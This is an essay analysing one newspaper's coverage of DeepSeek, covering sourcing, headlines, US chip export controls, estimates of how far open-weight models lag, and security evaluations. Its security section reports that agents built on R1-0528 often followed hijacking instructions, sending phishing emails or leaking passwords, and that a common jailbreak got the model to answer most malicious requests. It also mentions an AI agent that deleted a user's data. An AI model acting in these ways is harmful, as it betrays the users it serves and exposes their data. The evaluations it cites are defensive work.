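All the praise in the free part of "Meet DeepSeek" comes from Fan. A blog has reposted what seems to be the full article, with an opening that matches SCMP's. In it, Jiang and Perez also quote Karpathy and Jia Yangqing, founder of the cloud start-up Lepton AI, who credited DeepSeek with "simple intelligence and pragmatism". They mention that Jia is a former Alibaba vice-president and that Alibaba owns SCMP. All these comments come from posts on X, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the reporters' questions.

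The reposted text also mentions that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT when asked which model it was, as the OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer had pointed out. Jiang and Perez followed this with a reply from the machine-learning specialist Aakash Kumar Nain, who said the mistake was common because so much online text was already "GPT-contaminated". They added that a group of Chinese and American researchers had "echoed" Nain after finding the same confusion in a quarter of the 27 models they tested. But those researchers mainly blamed hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, rather than contaminated text. DeepSeek later admitted that V3's web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which fits Nain's explanation better.

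Harsher critics had appeared by the end of January. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accepted that R1 could compete with the best American models but alleged that DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Elon Musk seemed to agree. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the model "impressive" and promised better ones. The free text of the feature includes none of these reactions, and in the free text on R1-0528 Jiang cites only DeepSeek. The free text of all three articles also leaves out Chinese officials and DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, though the competitors were well placed to explain what its open releases meant for them.

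The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later argued in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that people had overrated the original R1. R1 arrived just before a run of American releases, and it showed users its reasoning, which most of them had never seen a model do. This helps explain why R1-0528, a clearly better model, caused much less excitement. Jiang's May article made no claim about excitement, so Mowshowitz's argument doesn't contradict it.

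### What open release had led to by 2026

After R1, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu released new models, and GZERO Media noted that many of the new Chinese models were free and open. DeepSeek did not start this practice. People could already download Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B when DeepSeek included it in its comparison tables for V3 in December 2024. But R1 made open release much more attractive to companies that had kept their models closed, and it helped some start-ups raise money. Wu Chenglin's start-up nearly folded three times before R1 and raised US$30 million in the year after it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after DeepSeek shock* (2026).

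DeepSeek has continued to publish its models' weights. In August 2026, Willison wrote about the latest release, a 304-billion-parameter version of V4 Flash, and thought it might offer the best value of any model available.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, found that DeepSeek was contributing to "a rapid rise" in the use of Chinese models worldwide but trailed American developers in adoption. Both can be true because Chinese models started from a low base.

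A later CAISI evaluation compared Hugging Face downloads in the first month after each model's release. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, had only 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. These figures imply that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many downloads as R1. A strong Chinese open-weight model could therefore attract few users, and an American company could overtake DeepSeek by releasing its own weights. Downloads are a rough measure because they miss people who use a model through an app or another company's servers.

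## How did the articles place DeepSeek in the US-China AI contest?

Jiang's articles mostly presented DeepSeek as a small Chinese challenger catching up with American giants despite US limits on chips. The most combative wording is in the headlines. Other reporters told the story in much the same way. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models with restricted chips, but it didn't show that the restrictions had stopped mattering. In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on one general index, and further behind on other tests.

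### The "young geniuses" profile

SCMP ran the profile 17 days after V3's release. Its thesis was that DeepSeek's staff was its "secret weapon" against richer American companies, a view Jiang attributed to insiders and Chinese media. He started from the author list of V3's technical report, which he said credits 150 Chinese researchers and engineers, plus 31 people who worked on data automation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

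The Korea Times' reprint names five members of the team. Gao Huazuo, who earned a physics degree at Peking University in 2017, and Zeng Wangding, who began a master's degree in Beijing in 2021, had made what DeepSeek called "key innovations" in MLA. Guo Daya, Zhu Qihao and Dai Damai had recently finished doctorates at Chinese universities. Jiang contrasted the team with the established researchers or holders of overseas computer science doctorates that most Chinese AI start-ups prefer. The best-known person in the article, Luo Fuli, had already left DeepSeek. Xiaomi's founder had reportedly offered her 10 million yuan (US$1.4 million) a year.

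The evidence for this hiring policy is decent but weaker than it looks. Five people are a small part of a team of 150, and the reprinted text does not break down the others by age or experience. Gao was not a new graduate, having finished his degree seven years before V3. For the general claim, Jiang relied on Liang, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in May 2023 that most of his core technical staff were fresh graduates or had a year or two of experience. Liang was still setting up the company then, but he said much the same to Yu in July 2024, adding that nobody on V2's team had returned from overseas. He also said that MLA began as one young researcher's idea, which a team then spent months getting to work.

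The description of Liang as a mentor comes from one anonymous former employee. This person said Liang was reserved and had good technical intuition, and that he made suggestions in group discussions instead of giving orders and often turned out to be right. Industry insiders and DeepSeek researchers had already described him to Yu as "not at all like a boss". The accounts agree, but the reprinted text includes none from anyone who disliked working for him.

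The word "geniuses" is harder to justify. Jiang put "young geniuses" in quotation marks without saying whose phrase it was, and later called the staff "AI wizards" in his own words. Liang had already told Yu "There are no wizards" in response to a question about a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards".

Jiang's biggest claim in the profile was that V3 "could offer a path for China to exceed the US in AI capabilities" despite limited access to advanced chips and funding. He gave this as the reason the breakthrough "is considered significant" but didn't say who considered it so. The point about funding may be fair for Chinese start-ups in general, but it fits DeepSeek badly, since Liang had said money was never its problem. It fits even less well now that DeepSeek has raised 105.5 billion yuan (about US$15 billion), according to a November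 2026 article on the Chinese site TMTPost that cited foreign media.

### What the headlines added

The table separates Jiang's own wording from claims that came from other people or from a headline.

| Wording | Where it appeared | Whose claim it was |
|---|---|---|
| "to beat US giants" | Headline of the profile | The headline's; the text has "take on" and attributes it to insiders and Chinese media |
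| "despite US sanctions" | Text of "Meet DeepSeek" | Jiang and Perez's own |
| "to take on OpenAI" | Headline of the hardware report | The headline's; the free text mentions OpenAI only as the maker of ChatGPT |
| "closes in on US rival OpenAI" | Headline of the R1-0528 report | The headline's, based on DeepSeek's benchmark results |

Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, so Jiang may not have chosen "beat" or "take on OpenAI". But he and Perez wrote "despite US sanctions", and Jiang used the same construction in April 2026, when he reported research by the consultancy Oxford Economics which found that China was gaining from the American data-centre boom "despite Washington's efforts to curb Chinese technology ties".

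Jiang's colleagues Zhuang and Zhang went further in *What does rise of AI firm DeepSeek mean for US-China tech war*, an SCMP report from the week of the January 2025 sell-off. They cited experts who said DeepSeek had exposed weaknesses in "small yard, high fence", the American policy of tightly guarding a few sensitive technologies. The experts also thought China might have a long way to go before it led the world in AI, a caveat that does not appear in the free text of Jiang's articles. SCMP's topic page on DeepSeek introduces the company by comparing it with "bigger US tech firms".

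American journalists also presented DeepSeek as part of a race between the US and China. Fortune wrote in January 2025 that Liang's breakthrough challenged the narrative that China lagged behind American tech giants. This was the usual framing in SCMP and elsewhere, and Jiang's wording was milder than that of some other coverage.

### Did DeepSeek show the limits of export controls?

The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but DeepSeek still built models nearly as good as the best American ones. Fan's remark in "Meet DeepSeek" that "resource constraints force you to reinvent yourself" suggests the controls may even have helped the company.

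*DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) developed that argument when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Chinese developers who could not get enough chips had to make their models more efficient, which allowed them to cut prices. American pressure also pushed China to make more of its own chips. DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the US if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips to China, though a switch to Huawei would also weaken American influence over Chinese AI.

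The history of the H800 weakens the case considerably. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with the 2022 rules, and the US barred its export to China in 2023. In his May 2025 report, Jiang wrote that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had "previously stockpiled" it, which implies that they bought their chips while the sale was still legal. V3 is good evidence that the original rules let a very capable chip through, but poor evidence about the stricter 2023 rules, which could not remove chips already in China. The ban's full effect would take years to appear, as the stockpiled chips aged.

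The stockpile was an important detail to include in a two-minute article. Jiang and Perez had written in "Meet DeepSeek" that sanctions "largely blocked" Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, but the free part of that article does not explain how DeepSeek got the chips it used.

Liang also thought the controls still held DeepSeek back. He named chip bans as his main problem, and he told Yu that Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were less efficient. They needed to double that again because their models learned less from the same data. Together, these made a roughly fourfold disadvantage, before counting any shortage of chips. DeepSeek was trying to close this gap, but extra chips are still useful to a more efficient developer.

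Amodei made a similar point in his January 2025 essay, arguing that the controls still mattered because companies tend to spend what they save through efficiency on training more capable models. Some people in China agreed that demand for computing power remained strong. This was a core conclusion of a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors on 26 January 2025, according to notes translated by ChinaTalk.

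V4 offers evidence for both sides of the debate over US chip export controls. Training it on Huawei chips would make DeepSeek less dependent on Nvidia. But Gordon also reported that DeepSeek expected to lower V4-Pro's price once Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 processors, so chips still seem to be scarce. American officials and developers have long claimed that DeepSeek relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, or on chips it used illegally in other Asian countries. If they are right, DeepSeek succeeded partly because the controls were poorly enforced. DeepSeek clearly showed that the controls did not keep a Chinese company far behind the frontier in 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows how much further it would have got without them.

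### Where the contest stands in late 2026

DeepSeek's running release list (DeepSeek, 2025) dates the V4 preview to 24 April 2026 and the general release of V4-Pro to 13 August. The company's technical report estimated that V4 was roughly three to six months behind the best models, while CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, estimated about eight months.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. It then looks for the time when the best American model had the same ability. V4 Pro scored 800 points, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is large:

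3^((1,260 − 800) / 200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were thus about 12 times V4 Pro's.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so private tests better measure how it handles new problems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models in general lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

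Other estimates cover more recent models or a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average for the first months of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, both cover cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis. GLM in the table is a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

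| Source | Date in 2026 | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April | V4 | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | May | V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | June or later | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

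Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. R1 was 130 days behind at launch, so by this measure the leading Chinese open model is now closer to the frontier than R1 was. In the 17-benchmark analysis, however, the gap was smallest around R1's release, so the trend also depends on which tests are used. Raschka also cautioned that American labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

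DeepSeek was not the clear leader among Chinese developers either. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), V4 Pro scored 52 in April, just behind models from Moonshot and Xiaomi at 54, while GPT-5.5 scored 60. DeepSeek's big advantage is price. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* reported that V4 Flash came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding tests and cost about 28 cents for output that cost US$25 on Opus. China has not exceeded the US in capability, as the profile suggested it might, but DeepSeek offers models not far behind the best at very low prices.

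### Security and censorship

The free-to-read text of Jiang's 2025 articles on DeepSeek does not discuss security, misuse or censorship. SCMP covered such concerns elsewhere. Its topic page lists an April 2025 video on South Korea's statement that DeepSeek had sent data and prompts to China.

In September 2025 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models. R1-0528, the upgrade Jiang had covered in May, was DeepSeek's most secure model but still did badly:

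- In simulations, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.
- With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

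Jiang could not have used these results in May, but they are a serious qualification to a story about DeepSeek catching up.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". He makes uncensored AI models and has a stake in the argument, but some of the criticism is fair. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", and outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's private tests. Hartford also noted that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that it had found no backdoors or spyware.

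His other objections are weaker. He wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but it had included OpenAI's gpt-oss. He also stressed that a model running on the user's own computer sends nothing to China. That is true of the weights alone, but an agent with access to email or the internet can still leak data if an attacker misleads it. CAISI's 2026 evaluation also found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency bent on discrediting DeepSeek would be unlikely to report.

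The US government has since acted on its concerns. In October 2026, Brand and Lambert reported in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that a Department of Homeland Security order restricts the use of DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

Jiang does write about security. In March 2026 he reported a second official Chinese warning about the AI agent OpenClaw and described a programmer who lost years of personal data when the agent deleted nearly everything on one of his drives. He also covered local governments offering subsidies for OpenClaw projects despite such warnings. These articles are only loosely comparable to his DeepSeek coverage, because OpenClaw is an open-source project, not a Chinese company's leading product. His April report on Baidu's stalled robotaxis is a closer comparison, because it raised safety concerns about a major Chinese company's technology.
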